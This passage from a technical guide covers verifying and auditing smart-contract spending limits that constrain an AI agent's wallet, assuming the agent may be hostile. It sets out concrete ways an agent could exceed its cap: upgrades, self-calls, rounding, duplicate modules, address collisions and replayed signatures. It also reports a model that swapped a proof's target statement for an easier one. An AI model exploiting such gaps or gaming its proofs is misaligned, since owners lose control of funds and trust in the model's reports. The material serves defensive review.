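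The price band also tightens the 3 per cent limit on the cost of a single trade. With an error of 0.5 per cent allowed on each asset's price, a large swap must cost no more than about 2 per cent at the quoted prices to stay below 3 per cent at the worst prices in the band. The three harmless scenarios that the guard blocked were swaps of 100,000 to 117,000 dollars that cost between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent.

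Ghosh suggests setting the budget in proportion to trading volume or expected costs. This would suit an honest agent that trades a lot, but a hostile agent can create volume by swapping the same money back and forth. A budget of 0.5 per cent of volume, for example, would permit another $5,000 of losses for every $1 million traded, so the contract would also have to cap the volume.

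## Where proofs and tests fall short of the stated properties

A verification tool proves one rule about a specific version of the code, under specific assumptions, and the owner's claim may be broader. The developer of the data-buying agent's account could therefore publish an accurate report with "verified" beside every rule and a passing test suite, but without a proof of any of the three claims about the limit. The table shows what such a report might contain.

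| Claim | Rule proved | Assumptions | Evidence | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than the cap leaves in one window | After any agent operation, G ≤ S and S ≤ H | A batch has at most three calls; a simplified token contract stands in for USDC | "Verified"; tests of single payments | Longer batches; functions that the simplified token lacks |
| The agent cannot change the bound | No function raises a cap unless the owner signed the operation | Delegatecalls change nothing; the rule skips `upgradeToAndCall` | "Verified"; tests that call `setCaps` from the agent's address | Replacing the account's code, and the caps with it |
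| The agent cannot gain permissions | Only `installModule` changes the module list | The owner signed every accepted signature for this account | "Verified"; a separate audit of each module | Who can call `installModule`; permissions stored elsewhere; reused signatures |

A reviewer can draw up the same table for a real product by reading the rules directly. Certora's *Static aToken V3*, a 2023 report on a token contract, describes the code as correct "with respect to the formal specification written by the Certora team". This wording is careful, but the owner still has to find out what the specification requires.

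### Rules that would pass for any code

A rule can pass because its assumptions contradict each other. The following rule is meant to show that a payment never causes the money that has left (G) to exceed the amount counted (S).

```
assume G == S
assume G == 0
assume S > 0
pay(to, a)
assert G <= S
```

The solver looks for values that satisfy the assumptions and break the last line. No values satisfy all three assumptions, so it finds none, and the tool reports success. The tool would also report success if `pay` sent the whole balance to the agent.

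A rule like this is usually built up over several revisions. The first assumption might have been added to remove a false alarm in which G was 90 and S was 10, the second might be left over from a rule about new windows, and the third might exclude a trivial case. In *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) report that the Certora Prover often failed to verify properties that were true, so they had to revise the specifications repeatedly, adding technical assumptions to exclude situations that could not occur.

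A vacuity check detects the contradiction. The tool replaces the rule's last line with `assert false`, which fails if any execution reaches it. If the rule still passes, no execution reaches that line, so the original pass verified nothing.

Certora's *5 Myths about Formally Verifying Smart Contracts* (2022) describes another empty rule, "if x = 5 then x > 0", which is true whatever the code does. Certora says its Prover includes simple checks for vacuous rules. A tool can detect this kind of rule by using the solver to check whether the assertion holds for arbitrary values, without the code.

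Neither check detects assumptions that exclude only the dangerous cases. With `assume the batch has one call`, many executions still reach the end of the rule, so `assert false` fails as it should, but the rule cannot detect a payment hidden in a second call. A reviewer therefore has to read every assumption and decide whether the agent could make it false. If it could, the developer has to prove the assumption or make the contract enforce it.

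### Sequences longer than the proof

A rule may also cover too few calls. Suppose a developer tries to save gas by storing only the last payment.

```
require last + a <= 100
last = a
```

When spending starts at zero, no two payments can total more than 100, so a verification rule that makes only two payments will pass. But the agent can keep making payments of 50 until the account is empty.

*Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024) found that the Certora Prover's rules could express sequences with a fixed number of calls but not sequences of arbitrary length. The induction used for the ten-line contract gets around this limit. An invariant that G never exceeds 100 would fail here, because the solver could start from G = 100 and last = 50, and another payment of 50 would then break the invariant.

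Loops cause the same problem within a single call. An account handles a batch in a loop, and many tools expand it into a fixed number of copies before passing it to the solver. If the loop might run longer, a tool can either report an error or assume that it never does. Under that assumption, a tool that makes three copies leaves every batch of more than three calls unchecked. If the account reads calls in groups of three and mistakenly counts only the first group toward the limit, the agent can make three payments of 1 USDC followed by one of 1,000, and the rule still passes.

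There are two good remedies. The contract can reject batches of more than three calls, so that the assumption always holds. Or the developer can prove a loop invariant, that after i calls the counter has risen by the sum of the first i payments. This proof covers batches of any length, but somebody has to find and state the invariant.

### Stand-ins for other contracts

Verifiers often replace an outside contract with a simplified version to avoid the false alarms that unknown code causes. In the 2024 benchmark, the Certora Prover failed to verify 65 of the 162 true properties it could express, and Bartoletti and colleagues name calls to other contracts as one of the causes.

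A proof can replace part of the code with a stand-in if the real code satisfies everything the proof assumes about the stand-in. Certora gives the example of a square-root function, which is slow to analyse. Many proofs need only the fact that a larger input gives a larger result, so the verifier can substitute an arbitrary increasing function and cut the running time from hours or days to minutes.

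For the data-buying agent, USDC could be modeled as a token with only two functions, `transfer` and `balanceOf`. G ≤ S is easy to prove with this model because nobody can withdraw money through an approval or a permit. The real USDC contract has both, so the proof doesn't show that the account blocks them. A sound model must allow every change to the account's balance that the real token allows. G ≤ S can then be proved only if the account rejects approvals and signatures from the agent.

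Tools can also assume by default that outside code does less than it can. In the 2024 benchmark, one contract had a function that called any address it was given, and another function, `set`, that changed a stored number. The Certora Prover wrongly reported that the first function always left the number unchanged, when the called contract could call `set` before returning. If the stored number were a spending counter and the call were a payment in ether, the recipient could change the counter in the same way and the tool could miss it.

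Bartoletti and colleagues also found that both Certora's tool and SolCMC (another name for SMTChecker, the model checker built into the Solidity compiler) could fail to account for ether forced into a contract. Another contract can do this by destroying itself and naming the first as the recipient of its balance. Suppose an account pays only when its ether balance exactly matches its own records. A tool might report that the two always match, but an outsider could force in a single wei and block every later payment. The tests used versions from early 2024, and the developers may have closed these gaps since.

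### Code that the model leaves out

Tools often analyse a slightly altered version of the original code. Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu took the properties from two of Certora's audits and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5 in plain English, along with the contracts. One audit covered Safe version 1.5.0 and the other covered infiniFi, a service that pays a yield on deposits of stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar). The researchers investigated the cases where GPT-5 and the Certora Prover disagreed.

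For six properties, the Prover had analysed a modified contract with delegatecalls disabled. The report did not mention this, but Bartoletti and colleagues found it in the record of the Prover's run and confirmed by hand that the original code violated all six. An owner who read "verified" would have believed something false about the deployed contract, though an outsider could not necessarily exploit the violations. The omission would be serious for an agent's account, because a delegatecall can rewrite the caps and the list of modules.

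In another 12 cases, the English description did not match the formal rule. Some descriptions omitted assumptions in the rule, and others differed from it by a symbol, such as "<" in one and "≤" in the other. A wrong symbol at the expiry time might give an agent one extra second, but a missing assumption can matter far more. For instance, a description might read "the agent can't raise its cap" when the rule adds "unless the account calls itself". In the allowlist example, the agent raised its cap through such a self-call.

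Proofs about signatures need some assumption, because no solver can prove that nobody will ever forge one. In one case, GPT-5 answered "unknown" because the property depended on a cryptographic assumption that the Prover makes internally. It is reasonable to assume that nobody can forge the owner's signature, but not that every valid signature was meant for this account, since the second assumption would hide the reuse of a signature that the owner made for a test account.

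Developers also exclude whole functions from a rule. The rule for the second claim skips `upgradeToAndCall` because the tool can't determine what the new code will do. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the claim depends on a separate proof that the agent can't reach that function. Without that proof, upgrading the contract may be the agent's easiest way to raise its cap.

The software around a contract is usually out of scope as well. Morpho's *Formal Verification* lists Bundler3, the lending company's contract for executing batches of calls, as formally proven, and gives the scope as "core logic". Morpho also publishes a software kit that prepares transactions for users. After a misconfiguration in that kit, Zhou announced on Morpho's website that the company would change the kit to prevent any direct approvals to Bundler3 and would monitor approvals made with other software. A proof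 of Bundler3's core logic can be correct and still fail to protect a user whose software approves the wrong contract. Morpho warns that incomplete specifications, human interpretation and bugs in the tools also limit what its proofs guarantee.

### Balancer and the property nobody wrote down

Balancer is an exchange on which traders swap tokens with pools, as on Uniswap. Its second version had undergone audits and formal verification before attackers exploited it on 3 November 2025. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than 100 million dollars across nine networks. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at over 125 million, including losses from projects that had copied the code. About 45 million of that was reportedly recovered.

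Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes what the company had proved in 2022 about the kind of pool that was attacked. Each pool issues tokens that represent shares in its assets. Certora proved that users' share balances never add up to more than the total supply of shares, and that nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool.

The attack exploited rounding. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the pool converted that amount to a common scale and rounded the result down before calculating the price. Suppose the conversion multiplies by 1.1. A trader who asks for 9 of the token's smallest units takes out the equivalent of 9.9, but the pool calculates the price of 9. The error is always less than one unit, which is negligible in an order of nine million units but about 9 per cent of what the trader takes in an order of 9.

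Pools normally hold far too many tokens for the rounding to matter. But these pools let traders swap the pool's own shares, and a trader could owe shares temporarily within one transaction. The attackers used borrowed shares to take out most of a pool's tokens, which left balances small enough for the rounding to matter. Their swaps then reduced the pool's calculated value, so they could cheaply buy back the shares they owed and keep the difference.

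Neither of the proved properties restricts how much a swap may take, so the attack did not have to violate them. Certora has since named two properties that would have caught the flaw: swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the trader started with, and no operation reduces the value of a share. The 2022 proofs also used simplified versions of the pool's mathematical functions, and Certora says such simplifications can hide small rounding errors. Certora's rule for swapping back and forth in Balancer's third version still uses a simplified pool because the real one is too complex for the Prover. Extra tests cover some of what the Prover couldn't check.

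Audits had not settled the question either. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, explain that their firm had audited the code before the vulnerable part was added.

A spending counter can fail in a similar way. Suppose an account records spending in whole cents and rounds each payment down, so that a payment of 0.009999 USDC counts as zero. On a network with very low fees, an agent could make 100,000 such payments and send nearly 1,000 USDC while S stayed at zero. S ≤ L would hold throughout, just as Balancer's two properties were compatible with the theft. G ≤ S would fail at the first payment if G counted the token's smallest units.

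### What 360 tests missed

Alchemy's smart account had 360 tests when Belenkov and colleagues audited it, and they rated their quality as "High". But the tests had missed both high-severity flaws: the account undercounted approvals, and all of its keys shared one permission record.

More tests of the same kind would not have found either flaw, because the faulty code gives the right answer when a test makes only one approval or registers only one session key. A suite of such tests can execute every line of the code and still miss both. To find them, a test has to combine two calls in a batch or compare two keys.

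The storage flaw also violated Alchemy's written specification, which gave the right formula. A test derived from the specification, such as one checking that two keys never use the same location, would have exposed the difference. Alchemy had 417 tests after the fixes, 57 more than before, but an owner can't tell from either total which combinations of calls and keys the tests cover.

### Measuring a specification with deliberate faults

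Mutation testing measures what a set of rules or tests can detect. A program makes small changes to the contract, such as deleting a line or swapping two symbols, and runs the rules on each altered version. If every rule still passes, none of them depends on the part that changed.

The table applies this to the ten-line contract from the section on the counter. The rules are that S ≤ L after every payment, that G ≤ S, and that only the owner can change L.

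| Deliberate fault | S ≤ L | G ≤ S | Only the owner changes L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete line 7, which adds the payment to S | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Delete line 6, which compares S + a with L | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Start each window at the first payment | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Let anyone call `setLimit` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Change "<=" to "<" in line 6 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

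Together, the rules catch four of the five faults. A developer who had proved only S ≤ L would have caught one. The rules miss the last fault because it makes the contract too strict. An agent with a limit of 100 could never spend the final unit. To catch this fault, the developer would have to add a rule requiring permitted payments to succeed.

The score may count harmless changes as misses. For example, changing `k >= 1` to `k > 0` in line 5 has no effect because k is a whole number, so no rule should fail. Even a high score shows only that the rules react to small changes in existing code. If the developer forgot that money can leave through permits, there may be no line about permits to change.

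Mutation testing might have helped with Balancer. Both 2022 rules would probably still have passed with the rounding direction reversed, which would have shown that no rule depended on it. In December 2022, Certora said it was still adding mutation testing to its product. Morpho now lists mutation tests among its security practices.

### How often the tools are wrong

All of this assumes that the tool gives the right answer for the rule and code it receives. Two benchmarks have tested this on contracts for which researchers had worked out the right answers, mostly by hand. The most important figures for an owner are how many properties a tool reported as true and how many of those were false.

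| Benchmark and tool | Tasks the tool could express | Reported as true | Actually false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Certora Prover | 263 of 323 | 104 | 7 (7%) |
| 2024, SolCMC with the Z3 solver | 170 of 323 | 88 | 2 (2%) |
| 2024, SolCMC with the Eldarica solver | 170 of 323 | 95 | 7 (7%) |
| 2025, Certora Prover | 494 of 667 | 254 | 58 (23%) |
| 2025, SolCMC | 254 of 667 | 86 | 14 (16%) |
| 2025, GPT-5 | 667 of 667 | 334 | 32 (10%) |

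The 2025 error rates are alarming, but they are not estimates for a professional audit, because Bartoletti and colleagues chose many of the properties for their dependence on obscure features of Solidity. They also wrote the specifications, so some of the errors may come from translating the properties into rules. Still, the figures show that a "verified" result can be wrong even for contracts of 28 to 303 lines, which are smaller than most smart accounts. *Neuroforger* (2026) also notes that such errors occur with relatively simple contracts.

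In principle, a reviewer can check a reported violation more easily than a reported proof, by running the counterexample. But according to *Neuroforger*, SolCMC produces a counterexample for only a small fraction of the violations it reports, and the Certora Prover's counterexamples may start from a state that the contract can never reach. Neither tool gives an explanation that a reviewer could check when it reports that a property is true, so for a large account it is worth proving the main property with two unrelated tools.

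An owner might want to know that, whatever the agent has done, there is always some call that recovers the money. Neither tool can express requirements like this in general, because they depend on whether a suitable call exists in every state the contract can reach.

### Whether AI-written proofs will close the gap

On the tasks that both could attempt, GPT-5 answered 91 per cent correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the Certora Prover. But GPT-5 explains its answers without proving them, and it may give a different answer if asked again. A more promising use of such models is to have them write proofs that another program checks.

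The best-known argument for this comes from Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2026) in *Vitalik*, a translated essay from May. He proposes that AI systems write both the code and a proof of its correctness in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. The code can then be fast even if it is unreadable, because people need to read only the statement being proved. A model can work unsupervised for hours, since Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. Buterin expects this approach to favour defenders in the long run, even as AI makes flaws easier to find.

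Automating proof work would remove an obstacle. The Tezos proof took three weeks, much of it spent on details that a machine could handle. In an April talk, *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) says that verification is cheaper than ever. A developer quoted in zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* reviews AI-written theorems on a phone and merges them when the automatic checks pass.

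Making proofs easier to produce does not help anyone choose what to prove, however. Hirai asks how people can know that a theorem corresponds to reality, and recommends programming languages simple enough to define in a few pages. Buterin also concedes the point, warning that developers forget to state important properties, rely on false assumptions and verify only part of a system. He reports that a model he was using once replaced the statement it was meant to prove with an easier one. Lean can't detect this, because the proof of the easier statement is valid. Someone has to settle the statement in advance and check at the end that it hasn't changed.

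Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes this objection further in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about proving AI systems safe. He argues that a proof based on a model of the world only moves the problem to showing that the model is accurate, and he would rather people spent the time working out what could go wrong. His point about models applies to smart contracts too, and the stand-in for USDC is a small example. He also considers neural networks far too large to verify, but that objection doesn't carry over, because a spending limit may take ten lines and runs on a machine with published rules.

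*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives some evidence for the objection. It describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developer, Cryspen, had partly verified. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof.

The two sides disagreed about what counted as verified. According to *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, the developer replied in February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* adds that the company documents what it has proved for each part of the library. That is the right practice, but users still have to check whether the documented proofs cover the function they call. By April, Symbolic Software had counted 16 vulnerabilities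 across six of the developer's projects, according to its report *The Verification Facade* (2026).

Buterin cites Kobeissi's findings, and their views are similar. Buterin thinks that proofs work best where the goal is much simpler to state than the code that achieves it. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* adds that verification is uneconomical in most settings and makes most sense for infrastructure on which many other systems depend. The first claim about a spending limit is a good candidate by both standards. "At most 100 USDC leaves in a window" is one line, while the account's code may have thousands, and many owners can use the same module. The third claim is less suited to proof, because a complete list of the permissions in an account with several modules may be nearly as complicated as the code.

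AI can also help find the missing statements. GPT-5 found the 12 mismatches between descriptions and rules in Certora's audits, which human readers of the reports had little reason to look for. Buterin suggests asking several people to list the properties they expect and then checking whether the program satisfies them all. A developer could also ask several models for such lists. The agent that the limit constrains should not be one of them, and it should not be able to edit the specification.

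### Agents that can find the gaps

The constrained agent may itself be able to find flaws in the contract. In 341 of the 2025 benchmark's tasks, the contract violated the property being checked. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, identified 309 of these violations, or 91 per cent. GPT-4, released in 2023, identified 61 per cent of the violations on which it gave a definite answer. Models newer than GPT-5 are probably better at this.

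GPT-5 also did well on larger contracts. In the two Certora audits, it usually detected the violations that the Prover had found and could describe a sequence of calls, starting from the contract's deployment, that led to them. It missed three violations, two of which depended on hooks, extra functions that run during a call. It found both when the researchers told it to pay attention to hooks.

These experiments are easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers told the model which property to examine. This difference matters little for a spending limit, because the agent already knows that the property is the limit itself and can often read the contract's source code online. The agent also needs to find only one sequence of calls that breaks the limit, whereas the owner needs the limit to hold for every sequence.

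An owner should therefore assume that the agent can find any gap in the last column of the claim table that a capable model could find. The developer can look first by giving a capable model the account's code and the agent's exact permissions, and asking it for a sequence of calls that breaks each claim. The developer can then run each sequence on a test copy of the chain to see whether it works. If the model finds no way to break a claim, the gap still stays in the table, and the owner can limit the possible loss by keeping less money in the account.

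## Checking the deployed contract and its settings

Even a proof without gaps does not protect an owner whose account runs different code, or runs the proved code with a cap of 100,000 USDC instead of 100. The reviewer therefore has to compare the proof with the live account. Most of this comparison is free because reading data from a blockchain does not require a transaction.

### From the live bytecode back to the proof

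A blockchain stores compiled bytecode, so the reviewer compiles the source code again and compares the result with the stored bytecode. The compiler settings have to match too, because even genuine source code produces different bytecode with the wrong settings. Safe's *Changelog* lists Solidity 0.7.6 with the optimizer off for version 1.5.0 of its account, while Arbiscan, a website for browsing the Arbitrum blockchain, lists Solidity 0.8.26 with the optimizer on for a Safe add-on called Safe7579.

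Safe provides a command, `local-verify`, that recompiles its contracts and compares the result with the code on the chain. Block explorers such as Arbiscan do the same and label a matching contract "verified". This label means only that the source and the bytecode agree, not that anyone has formally verified the contract.

Some matches are weaker than others. Monadscan, another explorer, labels one contract a "Similar Match" to a contract on a different chain and warns that its constructor might differ. A constructor runs once, at deployment, and sets the contract's initial stored values, so two contracts with identical bytecode can have different owners. A match can also go out of date. Blockscout verified the source of one contract on the Taiko network in September 2025, but it now warns that the bytecode has since changed and no longer matches.

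The code on the chain may also differ from the code the auditors read. Safe did not commission a new audit for version 1.4.1 because it judged that the changes since 1.4.0 had no security implications. That may well be right, but an owner who relies on the 1.4.0 audit should read the differences, which Safe publishes. Quantstamp's *Aave ERC-6900 Modules Audit Report 2026* (2026) covers only the exact code versions listed on its front page and excludes later features.

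A formal proof can apply to code that differs from the deployed contract. Certora, for example, changed the Safe 1.5.0 contracts slightly for its Prover, so the reviewer also has to read that patch and the mock guards used in place of real ones. Both appear in the record that Coveralls reproduces.

For a proxy, the reviewer mostly checks the implementation. A Safe account stores its implementation's address in its first storage slot, a design that Ackee Blockchain Security's *Safe Contracts 1.4.0 Audit Summary* lists among its warnings. The reviewer reads the address from that slot and compares the bytecode at that address. A minimal proxy has the implementation's address in its own bytecode, where nobody can change it. Arbiscan shows a minimal proxy for a permissions module called Roles and the separate address that holds the module's code.

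### Settings to read and settings to trust

The proof also assumes particular owners, modules and limits. The chain shows most of these, but not everything the owner needs to know about them.

| What the proof assumes | What the reviewer can read | What the chain does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The owners and the number of signatures required | The account's owner list and threshold | Who holds each key, and whether anyone has copied it |
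| The modules, guards and fallback handler | Their addresses, and the bytecode at each address | Flaws that nobody has found |
| The agent's address, caps, periods and spending so far | The spending-limit module's records | Whether the owner meant to enter those numbers |
| The allowlist | The module's records | What a permitted service will do after its next upgrade |
| No outstanding approvals | The token contracts and any approval manager | Permits that someone has signed but not submitted |

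The reviewer should take all the readings from the same block, because a setting could otherwise change between readings. The readings come from a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the chain, and a dishonest or faulty node could return false ones. Comparing readings from two unrelated nodes makes the reviewer much less likely to accept a false one.

Approvals take the most work to check. A token contract reports how much a particular spender may withdraw but has no function that lists all spenders, so the reviewer has to search its past approval events. Some approvals are recorded in a second contract, such as Permit2, which Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* describes. There, an account can give other spenders an amount and an expiry date. The account also has to approve Permit2 in the token contract, so a reviewer who checked only the token contract would see Permit2 but miss the spenders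 approved through it.

With Coinbase's spend permissions, the owner can sign a permission that the spender registers later. Coinbase's software adds the registration to the spender's first withdrawal, so the permission may not appear on the chain until money leaves. The only protection is a record of every message the owner has signed.

Each of these checks covers only one chain. An account may have the right cap on Base, an older module on Arbitrum and no owner on a third network. According to Safe's source code on Etherscan, if someone creates an account's proxy without setting it up, anyone can call `setup` and claim it. Before sending money to a familiar address on a new chain, the owner should check the account's owner list on that chain.

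### How the Safe Allowance Module grants a limit

The Safe Allowance Module is one contract that many Safe accounts share. For each account, delegate and token, it stores the cap, the amount spent, the reset period in minutes, the time of the last reset and a nonce, a number that increases with each transfer to prevent replays. Candide's *Allowance Module SDK Reference* describes functions for reading all five. To let an agent spend 100 USDC a day:

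1. The owner enables the module.
2. The owner registers the agent's address as a delegate.
3. The owner calls `setAllowance` with the agent's address, the USDC contract, 100,000,000 units and a period of 1,440 minutes.
4. The agent calls `executeAllowanceTransfer`, or signs the transfer and lets someone else submit it. In Safe's sample code, the signature covers the account, token, recipient, amount, nonce and any fee for the submitter.
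5. The module resets the amount spent if the period has passed. If the payment fits within the cap, the module adds it to the amount spent and makes the account transfer the tokens.

This covers the window cap in the data-buying specification but not the cap per operation. The module has only one record for each delegate and token, so one agent can't have both a lifetime budget and a recurring one for USDC.

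The record has no expiry date either. Candide's software names the reset period `recurringAllowanceValidityPeriodInMinutes`, which is easy to misread as an expiry. An owner who enters 43,200 minutes, expecting the permission to end after 30 days, gives the agent a new 100 USDC every 30 days until somebody revokes the permission. A GitHub Gist containing one `setAllowance` call shows that the reset period field has 16 bits, so the period can't exceed 65,535 minutes, or about 45 days.

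The same call suggests that the start delay may not work as Candide describes. Candide says the setting is a number of minutes to wait, but the corresponding field in the call contains 28,825,613. Counted in minutes from 1970, when computer clocks conventionally start, that is a time in October 2024. An owner who relies on a delayed start should first try a payment before the intended start time on a test network.

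### Three flaws that version 1.0.0 fixed

Candide's *Allowance Module v1.0.0 Migration Guide* lists three security fixes since version 0.1.1 and names Certora and Ackee as the auditors of the new version. As Candide describes them, none of the three flaws let a delegate take more than its cap. Safe Foundation's list of audits has reports for module versions 0.1.0 and 1.0.0 but none for 0.1.1.

The first flaw let outsiders repeat old payments. The nonce has 16 bits, so it started over after 65,535, and signatures that the module had already accepted became valid again. Safe Foundation confirms that this allowed replays for the same delegate and token. Suppose an agent had signed a payment of 20 USDC to a seller with nonce 7. When the nonce reached 7 again, the seller could submit the old signature and collect another 20 USDC. The module applied the spending cap to replays as it did to any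 other transfer. The flaw broke the rule that the delegate authorises each payment, but a hostile delegate gained nothing from it because it could already sign new payments.

The fix limits a delegate to 65,534 transfers of a given token from a given account, after which the module rejects any more. An agent that pays for data every ten seconds would reach that limit in less than eight days. Candide suggests registering a new delegate address, but the new address has its own counter, so on the day of the change the agent can spend up to the cap under each address.

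The second flaw affected only availability. If a token reported a failed transfer by returning `false`, version 0.1.1 still counted the amount as spent. An agent with a limit of 100 that tried to pay 60 would have 40 left to spend, although the seller received nothing. G ≤ S still held. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze found the same fault in MetaMask's enforcer. Version 1.0.0 of Safe's module cancels the whole call in this case, including the change to the counter.

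The third flaw concerned revocation. The module looks up delegates by six bytes of their 20-byte addresses, and Candide says that two addresses with the same first six could be confused. An owner who tried to remove one could remove the other. This did not raise anyone's cap, but the transaction succeeded, so the owner could believe that a revocation had worked when it had hit the wrong address. Version 1.0.0 compares the full address and rejects a mismatch. (In Solidity, converting an address to a 48-bit number normally keeps the last six bytes, so anyone testing for collisions should check which six the code uses.)

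Two random addresses have about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of matching in a given six bytes. But an agent that chooses its own key can search for a match, and at a billion addresses a second it could try 281 trillion in about three days. A reviewer who assumes the agent is hostile therefore has to consider that such a collision could be deliberate.

### Moving an existing account

The new module is a separate contract with a new address, so its release did not change existing accounts. Candide's guide gives four steps, which the owner can put in one batch: enable the new module, register the delegates again, set their limits again, and disable the old module. The new module needs a function that Safe introduced in version 1.1.1, so it does not work with Safe accounts on version 1.0.0.

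If the owner skips the last step, the agent has two limits with separate counters and can spend up to the sum of both caps. The table assumes that each module allows 100 USDC a day and that both reset at midnight.

| Interval | One module | Both modules |
|---|---|---|
| One daily window | 100 | 200 |
| A few seconds around midnight | 200 | 400 |
| 60 hours | 400 | 800 |
| 30 days | 3,100 | 6,200 |

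If the old module resets at noon instead, the agent can still take 400 USDC, but it needs about 12 hours. No proof about either module alone would reveal the problem, because each enforces its own cap. The reviewer finds it by reading the account's list of modules.

Even a complete migration can let the agent spend a full extra limit on the day of the change, because the new counter starts at zero. An owner can avoid this by disabling the old module one day and creating the new limit the next.

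Disabling a module also leaves its records in place, because they are stored in the module rather than the account. If someone later re-enables the module, the agent's old limit works again. The owner should therefore delete the old limits before disabling the module. Ackee Blockchain Security recommended a similar clean-up for another Safe module in its *Fluidkey Earn Module Audit Summary*.

Developers can also enable the old module by mistake. Safe publishes a registry of module addresses by version and network, and its guide for AI agents shows how to look up the Allowance Module there without specifying a version. According to NewReleases' *safe-global/safe-modules-deployments v3.0.3*, one release of the registry added version 0.1.1 for Base and Ethereum Classic. Candide lists the new module's address as `0x691f59471Bfd2B7d639DCF74671a2d648ED1E331` and the old one's as `0xAA46724893dedD72658219405185Fb0Fc91e091C`.

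### Repeating the checks after a change

An installed module can bypass even a perfect spending limit on the agent and empty the account. On 1 June 2026, an attacker drained dozens of Safes belonging to users of GnosisPay, a payment service. CertiK's *GnosisPay Incident Analysis* traces the theft to a module meant to delay transactions. The attacker supplied nested signature data that directed the module to a contract that approved everything, then queued 41 transactions, waited for the delay to end and executed them.

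Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) identifies the flaw in two third-party modules: Delay version 1.1.0 and Roles versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. An owner with an up-to-date list of modules and versions could check for it in a minute. The attack also shows why someone should monitor the account, since a delay helps only if the owner notices what is in the queue.

After a new module is installed, the reviewer has to repeat the escalation review, which covers who may install modules and what each one can make the account do. Switching an existing module on or off also requires a check. For example, Cantina found that Optimism's extension for Safe accounts compared two related waiting periods only while both parts of the extension were active, so an owner could set an unsafe combination while one part was off.

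After an account is upgraded, reviewers need to repeat the whole comparison from bytecode to proof, and add-ons may no longer be compatible. For example, an owner might upgrade to Safe 1.5.0 to get the new guards for module transactions announced in Safe Foundation's *Introducing Safe v1.5.0*. But Optimism designed its extension for version 1.4.1 and does not guarantee its behavior with other versions. Developers can automate part of the repeated work. The rules for Safe's ERC-4337 module, for instance, came with a workflow file for running them on GitHub.

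A changed limit needs only a short check. The owner should read back the stored values, including the amount spent, because deleting the Allowance Module's record and creating a new one resets that amount to zero. An agent that has already spent 100 that day can then spend the new cap as well.

### How quickly a revocation takes effect

A revocation takes effect when the chain executes it, and for an account with several owners, most of the delay comes from waiting for owners to sign. Suppose a thief copies the agent's key, and revoking it requires two owners' signatures. The first owner notices the theft at 18:00, but the second can't sign until 02:00. If the daily limit resets at midnight, the thief can take the full daily limit twice.

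The thief may also see the pending revocation and offer a higher fee to have a payment processed first. Ackee's summary for Safe 1.4.0 includes a warning that others can front-run a call to `disableModule` in this way. The owner should assume that the thief will take whatever remains of the current window's limit.

The Allowance Module gives the owner three ways to stop an agent's payments. Deleting a limit stops payments in one token. Removing the delegate stops all of the agent's payments, and Candide recommends deleting the delegate's limits in the same call unless that uses too much gas. Disabling the module stops every delegate at once, which is the safest choice when the owner does not yet know which keys a thief has. Candide's function returns the delegate list in pages, so after removing a delegate the owner should read every page.

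Payments the agent has already signed also fail after any of these steps, but they may work again if the owner gives the agent a new limit. Safe's sample signature has no expiry date, and deleting a limit sets every value to zero except the nonce. Keeping the nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old payment, but it also leaves an unused payment with the right nonce. Suppose the agent signs a payment of 80 USDC to a seller, and the owner deletes the limit before the seller submits it. If, a month later, the owner gives the same agent a new limit of 100 USDC, the seller can submit the old signature and collect the 80. The owner can prevent this by giving the agent a new key with each new permission.

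Moving to a new module should also invalidate old signatures, but only if each signature covers the module's address. Cantina found that signatures for Optimism's timelock did not cover its address, so the same signature would work on an upgraded version. Optimism documented this behavior but did not change it. Operations that go through Safe's ERC-4337 module are easier to contain because they can include an expiry time. Coveralls reproduces a rule that checks that the module passes on this time during validation.

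None of these steps cancels approvals, which stay in the token contracts and in Permit2. According to ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit*, the `lockdown` function sets the approvals on a given list to zero, and `invalidateNonces` cancels unused signed permits. The owner needs both, because someone could otherwise submit an old permit after the lockdown and restore the approval. The owner must also repeat the revocation on every other chain where the agent has a limit.
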